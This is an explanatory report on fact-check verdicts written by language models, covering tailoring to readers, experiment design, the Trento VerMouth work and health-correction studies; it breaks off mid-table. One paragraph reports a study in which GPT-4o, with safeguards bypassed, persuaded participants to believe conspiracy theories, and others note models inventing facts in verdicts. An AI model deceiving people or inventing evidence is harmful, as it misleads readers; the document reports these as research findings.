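# Fact-Check Verdicts Written by Language Models and the Effect of Tailoring Them to Readers

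## What a fact-check verdict is and how its effect on belief is measured

A fact-check verdict is a short text that gives a judgement on whether a public statement is true, and the reasons for it. Journalists at specialist organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain have written verdicts for well over a decade, but false statements spread faster than staff can check them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write as many verdicts as needed. They can also tailor each one to its reader's age, politics, personality or reasons for believing the statement. Researchers run experiments to test whether reading these verdicts reduces false beliefs, and the results depend heavily on what they compare and what they ask participants.

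### Claim, label, verdict and article

An entry in Full Fact's *Health* pages, dated 17 August 2026, has most of the parts of a fact-check. The claim, or the statement being checked, was that the brush used in cervical smear tests is sterilised in "cancer-causing" ethylene oxide. People had shared posts making this claim hundreds of times on Facebook, Instagram and X. Full Fact's one-sentence verdict was that overexposure to the gas can be dangerous, but medical devices sterilised with it "are not unsafe". The fact-checking article below the verdict sets out the evidence at length. The British medicines regulator reports no credible evidence linking the swabs to cancer, and Andrea Sella, a chemist at University College London, explains that manufacturers expose an item to the gas for seconds or minutes, then remove all of it before packaging.

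This verdict has no veracity label, the one-word part such as "true" or "false". The charity avoids ratings on principle, and Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions* call them "reductive" for claims that are neither simply true nor simply false. For Meta's fact-checking scheme on Facebook it did pick a category, "missing context", because the posts implied that smear tests are unsafe, which is false. (Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers, as Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, recounts, but Full Fact was still rating posts for it in Britain nineteen months later.)

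The smear-test claim is hard to label under any scheme because the literal statement is roughly right but the message is wrong. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "true" down to "pants on fire". Its "half true" covers a partially accurate statement that leaves out important details, and its "mostly false" covers a statement with an element of truth that ignores critical facts. Two careful people could give the smear-test claim different ratings. Fact-checkers word their verdicts more similarly when a claim is plainly false. The verdict in Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines don’t cause immunodeficiency syndrome* (2022) opens with the word "False", and PolitiFact's Kertscher gave a near-identical claim the same rating in *Claim that COVID-19 vaccinated in UK are developing immunity problems is false*.

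### How a model writes a verdict

Full Fact staff work out what the person making a claim meant, ask them for a source, gather evidence, consult experts when needed, and write the article. A second researcher reviews it before publication. The charity uses AI tools to find claims worth checking, but people write the fact-checks.

Automated systems follow similar steps. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. This report uses "verdict" to mean the label and its explanation together, whereas the survey uses it for the label alone and calls the explanation the justification.

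The baseline system in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a contest on claims that combine a picture with text, illustrates the sequence. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash model first writes five questions whose answers would help settle the claim. For the smear-test post, these might include whether ethylene oxide causes cancer and whether any of it stays on the brush. The system then searches for evidence and answers each question from what it retrieves. The model uses these answers to pick a label, then writes an explanation of that label from the same question-and-answer pairs.

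More recent agents search repeatedly. DEFAME, described in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), plans a search, retrieves evidence and updates a running record, and repeats these steps before it writes anything for a reader. Researchers commonly test such systems on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Its four labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) notes that AVeriTeC restricts the evidence to material published before the claim. Otherwise a system could find the professional fact check and copy its answer.

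Because the explanation comes after the label, readers get a fluent defence of the label even when it is wrong. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that gives a small Llama model the human fact-checker's verdict and has the model write a full article supporting it, which is sensible as long as the verdict is right.

### What can be fitted to the reader

A generic verdict is the same text for every reader. To write a tailored verdict, a model also needs a reader profile, which is the set of facts about a person that guides the rewriting.

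The lightest kind of tailoring changes tone and reading level. A reply to someone whose post shows fear about smear tests might begin by acknowledging the fear, and a plainer version might replace "carcinogenic" with "can cause cancer". Demographic tailoring varies the opening and examples by age, sex or education, so that a woman of 25 going for her first test reads something different from a woman of 60. In personality tailoring, the model fits the argument to traits from a questionnaire, perhaps stressing the safety checks on medical devices for a conscientious reader. Political tailoring can change the source, so that the same facts come from an organisation, a politician or a chatbot on the reader's side.

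Tailoring a verdict to the reader's own reasons is a deeper change than adjusting its voice, because it changes which evidence the text contains. Someone who thinks traces of the gas remain on the brush needs Sella's account of how manufacturers remove it, while someone who distrusts the regulator needs evidence from another source. Conversations in which a chatbot addresses a conspiracy theory the person already believes are also tailored in this way. A gain from this kind of tailoring may come from more relevant evidence rather than a more congenial voice.

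Any of these rewrites can reduce fidelity, which is how well the new version keeps the facts, label and qualifications of the original. For example, Full Fact's sentence on the smear test includes the concession that overexposure to the gas is dangerous. A friendlier version could easily leave this out, which would make it less accurate but might also make it more reassuring.

### Belief, and the things that stand in for it

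A correction, or "debunking", is any message meant to reduce belief in a false claim. Its effect on belief is how much it changes people's acceptance of the claim, which researchers usually measure by asking them. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 ("not at all accurate") to 3 ("very accurate"), and compared people who had seen a correction with people who had not.

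Discernment is the average belief in true claims minus the average belief in false ones. It measures how well readers tell the two apart, which belief in false claims alone cannot show. Suppose a set of verdicts lowers average belief in false claims from 40 to 30 on a 100-point scale, and lowers belief in true claims from 70 to 60. Readers have become more suspicious of both but no better at telling them apart, so discernment stays at 30 points. Corrections can also affect claims they never mention. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* summarises work by Pennycook and colleagues, who found that labelling only some headlines as false made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate. Altay and colleagues looked for such spillovers from user comments and detected none.

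Backfire means that a correction strengthens the belief or attitude it was meant to weaken. To show it, researchers have to find that the average rating ends up higher in a group that saw the correction than in a group that didn't. A few people whose belief rose after a verdict are not evidence of backfire, because individual ratings vary randomly from one measurement to the next.

Many studies of model-written text ask whether a verdict is persuasive, helpful or well written, which is easier to measure than whether it changes belief. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, list perceived effectiveness separately from belief change, attitude change and behaviour. The distinction matters because a person who never believed the smear-test claim can still find the rebuttal excellent. Russo (2026), in *Through Smoke and Mirrors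 of the Post-Truth Era*, a doctoral thesis on verdict generation, acknowledges that its human raters are all bystanders, so their scores do not measure whether a verdict changes a believer's mind. Russo explains that believers in a particular falsehood are hard to recruit and that experimenters hesitate, for ethical reasons, to expose people to misinformation. Some studies measure belief even less directly by using a simulated reader, a language model told to judge a text as a person with a given profile would. Its scores are predictions about people and still need to be checked against real people's responses.

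Willingness to share a post is a separate outcome from belief, though the two often move together. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, "false" labels cut rated accuracy by 0.58 points and sharing intentions by 0.52. But Altay and colleagues warn that stated willingness may not reliably predict what people actually share, since most social media users avoid sharing news or political material at all. They add that asking people to rate accuracy makes them think about it, which they seldom do while scrolling.

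### The four-arm design

To test whether tailoring helps, an experimenter can randomly assign readers to four groups, or arms. One arm sees no correction, and another sees the generic verdict. The matched arm sees a verdict tailored to each reader, and the mismatched arm sees one tailored to somebody else. For example, an introvert in the mismatched arm might see a verdict written for a highly extraverted reader.

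Comparison with the no-correction arm shows whether any of the texts reduces belief. Two further comparisons, both in points of belief reduction, test the tailoring. Matched minus generic measures how much a publisher would gain by using tailored texts instead of one text for everyone. Matched minus mismatched shows whether the fit to the reader matters, because both texts were rewritten in the same way and differ only in which readers they suit.

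An invented example shows why a study needs both. The figures are average belief in a false claim, from 0 to 100, after reading.

| | Rewriting did the work | Fit did the work | Misfit did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Generic | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Matched | 47 | 47 | 52 |
| Mismatched | 47 | 52 | 57 |
| Matched minus generic (reduction) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Matched minus mismatched (reduction) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

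Under "Rewriting did the work", the generic verdict lowers belief by 8 points and both tailored versions lower it by 13. An experimenter with only the generic and matched arms would attribute the extra 5 points to personalisation, but readers who got a version written for someone else showed the same drop. Perhaps the model, when told to write for a particular person, produced something longer or warmer, or added a concrete example. The sensible response is to show everyone one of the rewritten texts, without collecting personality scores.

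In the "Misfit did harm" case, an experimenter who compares only matched and mismatched verdicts finds a 5-point advantage for matching, even though the matched verdict does no better than a generic one. The difference comes entirely from mismatched verdicts putting readers off. Avoiding this mistake requires a generic arm with a well-written text, since almost any rewrite can beat a dull paragraph. Noels and colleagues describe mixed results for political messages too, with tailored versions not always more effective than high-quality generic ones.

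### How many readers a comparison needs

Studies use different scales, so researchers often state a difference as an effect size, d. This is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. If answers in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 5-point gain is d = 0.2.

With n people per arm, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives n ≈ 16/d². Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes about 400 people per arm, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600.

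The rule also applies to findings of "no difference". With 400 people per arm in the invented example, the 95% margin of error on any comparison is about 3.5 points either way. An observed gap of zero between matched and mismatched texts would therefore still be consistent with a modest benefit from matching.

Adjusting for each person's belief before the correction reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final belief comes from differences in initial belief. If the two correlate at r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². At r = 0.7, this roughly halves it, to about 800 per arm for d = 0.1. Collecting several ratings from each person also helps, though less than collecting the same number of ratings from new people.

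### What human-written labels and corrections achieve

The largest body of evidence concerns warning labels. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts, either without labels or with labels on most of the false ones. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, relative to the levels in the unlabelled group. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the corresponding reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Maldita.es also cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European users who were about to share a post decided not to after seeing a warning, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would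 have decided not to anyway.

The effect of a label looks modest when measured in standard deviations. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that a "False" label on a post lowered belief in its claims by 0.23 standard deviations.

Short corrective comments from other users have a much smaller effect. Altay and colleagues showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no corrections, a second saw brief user comments debunking four of the false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact check. The comments lowered belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on four-point scales, or 1.2% to 11.6%. In the main analysis, only two of the twelve comparisons with the uncorrected group were statistically significant, both for comments with the link in India.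 Adding the link did not significantly increase the comments' effect.

The effect was weak partly because British participants had little false belief to correct. Calculating from the published percentages, those who saw no corrections rated the false claims at only about 0.85 out of 3, compared with roughly 1.5 in India. Each country also had about 335 people per arm, which by the 16/d² rule is enough to detect a d of about 0.22 but not one much smaller. The comments were short, and participants could not click the links. Altay and colleagues allow that longer, more detailed corrections might work better, which is the argument for verdicts that give reasons.

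Fuller fact checks from professional organisations have a better record. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact checks reduced false beliefs in every country, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Other researchers have often found that the effects of corrections fade within days or weeks, so a measurement taken straight after reading probably overstates the lasting effect.

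It is uncertain how much tailoring could add to this effect. Labels changed belief less than half as much among people who distrust fact-checkers, and a text fitted to those readers might close some of the gap. But Altay and colleagues found that user corrections worked about equally well regardless of people's trust in the news or tendency to believe conspiracy theories. They also point to experiments in which the content of a correction mattered more than its source, which weakens the case for tailoring by political source. Any gain from tailoring is likely to be a fraction of the correction's total effect. If the total effect is 0.23 standard deviations and tailoring adds 0.05, a trial needs about 6,400 people per arm to detect the gain, without adjusting for earlier belief.

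Fact-checks rarely backfire. Russo's thesis, citing work from 2012, repeats the older view that a bare "false" label can strengthen the belief it denies. Thomas Wood, a co-author of the four-country study, recalls in IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study* that this was the consensus when the team began its research about five years earlier, but the team found no sign of backfire in any of the four countries. An average can hide backfire among a minority of readers, but the label experiments included the people most likely to react that way. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), a briefing on Martel and Rand's results, reports that labels reduced belief and sharing even among people who strongly distrust fact-checkers. Since generic verdicts seldom backfire, the absence of backfire from a tailored verdict is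 little evidence that tailoring helps.

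## Tone, emotion and length in verdicts written for social media

Daniel Russo, Marco Guerini and their colleagues in Trento, Italy, have worked since 2023 on tailoring the tone of verdicts. Their models adjust the tone of each reply to suit the post, so a furious post gets a more sympathetic reply than a neutral post does. The group has twice asked people which style of reply is better, but has not measured people's beliefs before and after reading a reply.

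### From summarising articles to answering posts

The group first produced verdicts by summarising fact-checking articles. An article contains all the information needed for a verdict, but it is too long for a reply, and Russo points out that social media users seldom follow links. The early systems selected the sentences in the article closest in meaning to the claim, and a summarising model condensed them into a verdict. These verdicts were closer to the journalists' own when the model's input included the claim as well as the article.

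The models also picked up house style. One trained on PolitiFact's verdicts answered a British claim about falling university applications and ended with "We rate this claim True", although Full Fact, which had checked the claim, avoids ratings. Another, trained on Full Fact's verdicts, answered a claim that PolitiFact rated "half true" with three sentences of evidence and no label. A change of style can therefore determine whether readers get a veracity label. A single model trained on both sets reproduced each style about as well as two separate models. Fact-checkers have since told Russo that matching house style is a practical necessity, because heavy editing uses up the time a draft was meant to save.

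### Building the VerMouth dataset

Journalistic verdicts can look out of place under an emotional post. Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation*, therefore built VerMouth, a dataset of 11,990 social media posts with a reply to each. They started with 1,838 triplets from Full Fact's website, each containing a claim, the article that checks it and the verdict. They had ChatGPT rewrite the claims as posts and the verdicts as replies, and left the articles unchanged.

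In one prompt, the model had to tweet the claim as an ordinary person would. In another, it had to write a personal tweet as someone who felt a particular emotion about the claim: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. The model then had to rephrase Full Fact's verdict as a polite reply to the new tweet that was "empathetic and apolitical". It never had to work out whether the claim was true.

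Two students edited the model's tweets and replies. They left invented details in the tweets, which did not have to be accurate. In one tweet, the model had changed "almost 300" young people to 291, which made the fictional author sound well informed. The students held the replies to a stricter standard, removing invented facts, political calls to action and stock phrases such as "I understand your concern about". Where a claim was partly right, they could add "yes, you're right, but" to make the reply a two-sided message. They changed 91% of the general social media verdicts and 96% of the emotional ones, though the second figure covers only 2,609 of the 10,152 emotional replies in the dataset.

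The editing guidelines allowed the content to change along with the tone. The editors restored a missing fact only if the argument depended on it, and they kept a new statement if it was true or an opinion. The verdicts also got longer, from an average of 34 words in Full Fact's versions to 51 in the social media versions and 58 in the emotional versions. Comparing the styles therefore also means comparing different lengths and, to some extent, different facts.

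### One claim in three styles

A claim about vaccine makers shows what the rewriting does.

| Style | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Journalistic | Vaccine manufacturers have no liability. | Covid-19 vaccine makers are "immune to some, but not all, civil liability". |
| Social media | "BREAKING": a court has ruled that nobody can hold vaccine makers accountable for their products. | The makers do have some protection, but they are "still subject to civil liability for certain issues". |
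| Emotional (anger) | Someone who lost a loved one to "vaccine complications" is furious that the makers have "zero liability". | "I can't even begin to imagine the pain your loss has caused you." The makers' immunity is not absolute, and a government programme compensates people who had serious adverse reactions. |

All three verdicts give the same judgement on liability. The emotional one also mentions the compensation programme, which is probably the most useful fact in the table for a bereaved relative. If readers preferred this version, it would be hard to know whether they liked the sympathy or the extra information.

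Both social replies also leave part of the post unanswered. The reply to the second post doesn't mention the court ruling, which ChatGPT invented. The reply to the third offers sympathy for the death but doesn't address whether a vaccine caused it. Full Fact's original verdict had no reason to discuss either point, but under a real post, some readers would take the sympathy as agreement about the cause. The emotional reply ends with "I hope you do better soon", which reads more like a reprimand than condolence, and the editors left it in.

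### Which verdicts the raters preferred

Russo and colleagues trained three copies of PEGASUS, a summarising model, each on the same amount of data but in a different style (journalistic, social media or emotional). On social media posts, the social media copy scored 0.337 on a measure of word overlap with the edited replies, against 0.244 for the journalistic copy. This is weak evidence of quality, since the edited replies are themselves in the social media style and a model scores higher for repeating their phrases.

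The team then showed three people 180 claims, 60 in each style, with one verdict from each model. The raters ranked the verdicts by how well they countered the possible misinformation in a post, from 1 (most effective) to 3, with ties allowed. These are the average ranks, so lower is better.

| Verdict style | Journalistic claims | Social media claims | Emotional claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalistic | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
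| Social media | 1.93 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Emotional | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.80 |

Raters strongly preferred journalistic verdicts for journalistic claims but liked them least for ordinary and emotional social media posts. They slightly preferred emotional verdicts to social media ones for ordinary posts, and the reverse for emotional posts, so the verdicts that exactly matched a post's style were not the favorites. Russo and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes preferred the social media model's verdicts because they tended to be mildly empathetic.

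These gaps are small, and the order in the social media column could easily be due to chance. If the raters had no real preference, two average ranks would typically differ by about 0.1 if each person ranked every claim, and by nearly 0.2 if they divided the claims between them. The clearest preference in the table is for plain verdicts on plainly worded claims. In the 2026 thesis, Russo still describes adapted verdicts as "widely preferred" for social media posts, which is strong wording for a lead of 0.11 to 0.25 of a rank among three raters.

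In short interviews afterwards, the raters explained that too many facts and figures made a verdict seem less effective and that they generally disliked wordy explanations. They appreciated some empathy and said it made a long reply easier to accept, but too much of it put them off.

Russo and colleagues call the first complaint an "overkill backfire effect", after research from 2006 and 2007 on hindsight bias and causal explanation. The raters reported only an impression of the text, so this isn't backfire in the usual sense.

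The psychological research that Russo reviews in the thesis gives mixed guidance on length. The most effective corrections include a detailed refutation and an alternative explanation, which take space, yet Russo also advises offering only a few arguments. A verdict can do both by explaining one point thoroughly instead of listing six. The research therefore doesn't show that shorter verdicts are better, and a verdict shortened to please impatient raters could lose the explanation that makes it effective.

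According to the same review, a correction can benefit from calming people when the falsehood frightens them, but when the falsehood plays down a real danger, an accurate correction works partly through the emotion it arouses. VerMouth's prompt specifies the same polite sympathy for every reply, which suits a frightened parent better than someone who wrongly believes a disease is harmless.

### Verdicts from retrieved evidence

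The 2023 models needed an English fact-checking article about the exact claim. The group later relaxed both requirements. Professional fact-checkers wrote verdicts in eight European languages for a dataset called EuroVerdict, and Russo found that performance fell only modestly when the evidence was in a different language from the claim. *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (Russo, Menini and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) tested systems that must find their own evidence before writing.

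The tone of a post affected how often a search found the right fact-checking article. A keyword method ranked that article first for 90% of neutral claims, but for only 77% of social media posts and 78% of emotional ones, because personal stories and hashtags surround the factual claim. The results of a retriever built on a language model varied much less, at 96%, 94% and 94%.

Retrieval became harder when the team removed the fact-checking articles and left only the sources behind them, as is the case for a new claim that has not yet been fact-checked. The better retriever then found at least one relevant passage in its top ten for 68% of neutral claims and 64% of emotional posts. When a model first reduced each emotional post to its factual claim, the figure for those posts rose to 67%. It therefore makes sense to remove the emotion for the search and respond to it only in the reply.

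For the human evaluation, the team compared four verdicts on each claim:

- A "zero-shot" verdict, which Meta's Llama-2-13b model wrote from an instruction and the retrieved evidence.
- A "one-shot" verdict, for which the same model also saw one worked example.
- A "fine-tuned" verdict, from a version of the model with further training on about 200 verdicts in the relevant style.
- A "gold" verdict, meaning Full Fact's own text or the VerMouth rewrite of it.

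The instruction asked for at most three sentences that matched the style of the claim and addressed any emotion in it. Three experts in language technology compared the verdicts in pairs. For each pair, they said which verdict contained more information supporting its stance, which responded better to the emotion in the claim, and which answered the claim better overall, the measure of "effectiveness". With six pairs for each of the 72 claims and three questions per pair, they made 1,296 judgements.

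Raters strongly favoured the zero-shot and one-shot verdicts for information, and the gold and fine-tuned ones for empathy. They also rated the zero-shot and one-shot verdicts more effective on average, though this lead was largest for neutral claims and shrank as the claims became more emotional. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.8 for information but only 0.6 for empathy and effectiveness.

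This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 interviews, in which too much information counted against a verdict, because the comparison had changed. Full Fact writes its verdicts to sit above a full article, so they can seem thin on their own, which Russo and colleagues offer as a possible reason for the result. The fine-tuned model had learned to write the same way. Readers may dislike verdicts with either too little or too much information, which would fit both evaluations, but neither study varied length alone.

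Verdicts with more information also tend to do better on the question about information, whether or not the information is right. One published example concerns the claim that nearly half of people who catch Covid develop depression afterwards. Full Fact explained in two sentences that the research measured depression among survivors, not whether it began after the infection. The zero-shot verdict has five sentences, despite the limit of three. It makes the same point, adds useful detail about the missing comparison group, and then states that people with depression may be more likely to have long-term symptoms after Covid. None of the ten passages the system retrieved supports this last statement. A rater who counts reasons could easily choose the zero-shot verdict even though one of its reasons is unsupported.

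Changing the tone can also reduce fidelity. For the claim that face masks cause low oxygen levels, the fine-tuned model's neutral verdict was "No", followed by a statement that the evidence suggests they don't. Its social media verdict thanked the poster for "sharing this information", conceded that masks might cause some difficulty breathing, and denied only a "significant" drop in oxygen. The emotional version acknowledged the poster's worry and kept the full denial, but supported it by saying that "many fact-checkers have debunked this claim", which is a weak argument for anyone who distrusts fact-checkers.

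Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models follow instructions on length and tone much better. The split between informative and empathetic verdicts may have arisen partly because a small, older model could not do both well in a single reply.

### Whether a preferred verdict corrects more

A verdict people like may also correct them better, because people don't learn from a reply they stop reading, and a hostile one may make the poster defensive. Russo set out to learn whether empathetic framing could reduce such reactions and make verdicts more persuasive. The rankings show only that three raters at a time considered certain replies better suited to certain posts, which is narrower than Russo's conclusion that the way a verdict communicates is "central to its effectiveness".

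The reply that raters like most may also not be the one that best corrects a false belief. Raters knew from the wording of the 2023 question that the post might contain misinformation, so they were already on their guard when they judged the replies. A reply can also become more agreeable by conceding more, as the social media verdict on masks did, and it would then rank first while doing less to change the belief.

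Replies on social media can also correct people who only read the exchange, and they usually outnumber the people who post. A reply full of sympathy suits the angry person who wrote the post, but it may seem odd to a calm stranger who just wants to know whether the claim is true. VerMouth matches each verdict to the poster's apparent mood, which is a poor guide to the mood of other readers.

Recent experiments that measure belief offer only indirect evidence. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o, with its safeguards bypassed, argue for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against one with others. They then told the misled group that the model had deceived them, and a second copy of the model rebutted every false claim from the conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before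 the experiment. A point-by-point rebuttal is close to what the Trento raters called too much information, yet it did not backfire on average. However, the experiment did not compare it with a shorter or warmer rebuttal, and learning of the deception may have caused much of the drop.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust favourable ratings. After the conversation, participants rated the model's arguments, collaborative tone and impartiality. Their evaluations of AI improved over the study, even though the model had been persuading some of them to believe something false.

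*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people who received personalised replies from a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.1 in a control group that had no bot. The difference therefore includes the effect of getting any factual reply. Neither experiment varied tone or length.

Altay and colleagues found that user comments barely changed belief. These comments are probably the closest match to a VerMouth reply, since both are brief, informal and addressed to a post. The researchers suggest that longer corrections might work better, but the interviews in Trento would lead a designer to try shorter ones.

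An experiment could separate these possibilities by using four versions of each verdict, short or long and plain or empathetic. Versions of the same length would contain the same facts, and participants would rate the claim before and after reading. Researchers would have to recruit people who believe the claim, and would need about 1,600 of them for each tone to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

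Russo now treats tone as a superficial part of the problem. The systems in the thesis adapt to the platform and to the emotion in a post, but they have no information about the reader's prior beliefs, politics or culture. Russo accepts that an accurate, well-styled verdict may therefore fail to persuade, and recommends that future systems choose their arguments, as well as their wording, to suit the person they are answering.

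## One-sided, two-sided and simplified health corrections

A one-sided correction gives only the evidence against a false claim. A two-sided correction also acknowledges a point in the claim's favour, or the worry behind it, while still arguing against the claim. Russo's editors wrote two-sided replies when they added "yes, you're right, but" to a verdict. Writers of health corrections often have to choose between the two because, as Nan notes in *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026), many health claims are partly true or lack their original context.

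### An experiment on flu vaccination in pregnancy

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, recruited 543 adults through a Chinese online research platform. Each read a false statement advising pregnant women not to get the flu vaccine because of risks to mother and fetus, then read a correction. The one-sided correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The two-sided one first raised common worries about its risks, then rebutted them. Each version appeared under the name and logo of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, or of China's National Health Commission, or with no specific source. Participants saw one of the six combinations at random, then rated the statement "Pregnant women can safely receive the influenza vaccine" from 1 ("totally wrong") to 7 ("totally right"). These are the average ratings.

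| Source shown | One-sided | Two-sided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 | 0.47 |
| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 | 0.15 |
| No specific source | 5.26 | 5.59 | 0.33 |

Across the three sources, two-sided corrections averaged 5.65 and one-sided ones 5.34, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. Attributing a correction to the health authority had a similar effect, raising scores by 0.41 points over corrections attributed to the chatbot and 0.31 over those with no specific source. Scores for the chatbot and for no specific source did not differ significantly.

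A chatbot might have the most to gain from a two-sided message because it has no institutional reputation. The averages fit this idea, but the interaction between message and source was not statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of two-sided messages "did not meaningfully vary" by source. That conclusion is too strong for a study with about 90 people per version. The chatbot's gain was 0.32 points larger than the authority's, with a 95% margin of error of about half a point either way, so the data are consistent with either a large difference or none.

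Xu and colleagues propose that two-sided messages increase belief by seeming more persuasive, and that an official name increases it by making the source seem more credible. In their analysis, ratings of persuasiveness accounted for 0.28 of the 0.32-point advantage of two-sided messages. But participants rated the message and the claim in the same sitting, so people who already accepted the claim may have called the message convincing for that reason. The credibility explanation fits the results less well, because it predicts a 0.76-point advantage for the health authority over an unspecified source, more than double the actual advantage. Perhaps participants rated the unspecified source low on expertise because they had nobody to rate, but did not believe its message much less.

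The two-sided text also rebutted specific fears that the one-sided text did not address. Its advantage may come from that extra, more relevant evidence rather than from the concession. A fairer comparison would rebut the same fears in both versions and acknowledge them in only one.

The experiment had no uncorrected group and did not measure belief beforehand, so it ranks six corrections without showing that any of them reduced misbelief. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* provides the closest evidence of such a reduction. It reports that, among mothers and expectant mothers, corrections about COVID-19 had a medium-sized effect compared with an unrelated text.

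Other research also suggests that a chatbot's name does little by itself. Xu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Tang and colleagues on false claims about raw milk. Corrections reduced misperceptions for at least a week, and an AI label generally made little difference. But the label weakened an expert organisation's message when people read it before the false claim. In *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, Ou, Ho and Wijaya varied how expert a chatbot appeared, and participants found its two-sided corrections more credible when it seemed highly expert. Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend that chatbots base health corrections on official guidance, but they did not test a chatbot that cites an authority.

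### Why a concession can help or hurt

A reader who already worries about a vaccine's risks will notice if a correction ignores them, and may suspect the writer of hiding something. Acknowledging the worry can also make the exchange less hostile. *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger* (Ellwood, 2021) reports research in which two-sided messages that rebutted the opposing argument improved attitudes to vaccines by reducing anger. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024), by researchers outside the flu-vaccine team, reports three studies with 963 people in which two-sided messages made those with strong attitudes more open to contrary positions, though this falls short of changing their minds.

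Conceding a point to the other side can give readers a doubt they didn't have. In American research published in 1949, Hovland and colleagues found that one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed with the message, while two-sided messages worked better on people who disagreed.

A concession can also fail with committed believers. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) describes three experiments with 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works. The two-sided texts mentioned both individual studies favouring homeopathy and the scientific consensus that it does no better than a placebo. In the third experiment, a text with only the consensus changed the most minds, and three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The fourth gave participants the favourable studies first and had them rate the trustworthiness of research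 on homeopathy before they read the consensus. Having just called the research trustworthy, they may have found its overall conclusion harder to dismiss.

The flu correction raised worries and rebutted them, whereas the homeopathy texts presented real studies supporting homeopathy and contrasted them with the consensus. That probably explains much of the difference. Earlier persuasion research likewise finds that two-sided messages are usually more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answer the opposing argument, but sometimes less persuasive when they only mention it.

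Tailoring sidedness to the reader is therefore plausible. Someone who believes a false claim could get the two-sided version, and someone with no opinion could get the shorter one. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025) presents the two-sided version as a way to make people open to correction, and Xu and colleagues suggest that chatbots could use it when a user expresses doubt. But the flu experiment assigned versions at random and did not record prior belief, so it can't show whether choosing the version by reader would work better than giving everyone the two-sided one.

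### Model-written rebuttals to eleven vaccination myths

Models can write accurate rebuttals to well-known health myths. For *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) took eleven myths from a list by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. In July 2025 they presented each one to the free versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines.

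The researchers asked the models about each myth in two ways. A "curious skeptic" asked whether it was true. A "convinced believer" asserted that clear evidence and an expert consensus supported it, and asked the model to compile that evidence. Two medical experts, who did not know which model had written which reply, judged that all 66 replies refuted the myth. The median score for scientific accuracy was 4.5 out of 5 under both framings, but the share of replies scoring at least 4 for clarity fell from 97% with the skeptic's framing to 70% with the believer's.

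The team also calculated the Flesch Reading Ease score of each reply, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A text that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65, which is plain English. Text that scores from 31 to 50 is at college level, and text that scores from 0 to 30 is suited to college graduates.

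| Model | Curious skeptic | Convinced believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 30.0 |
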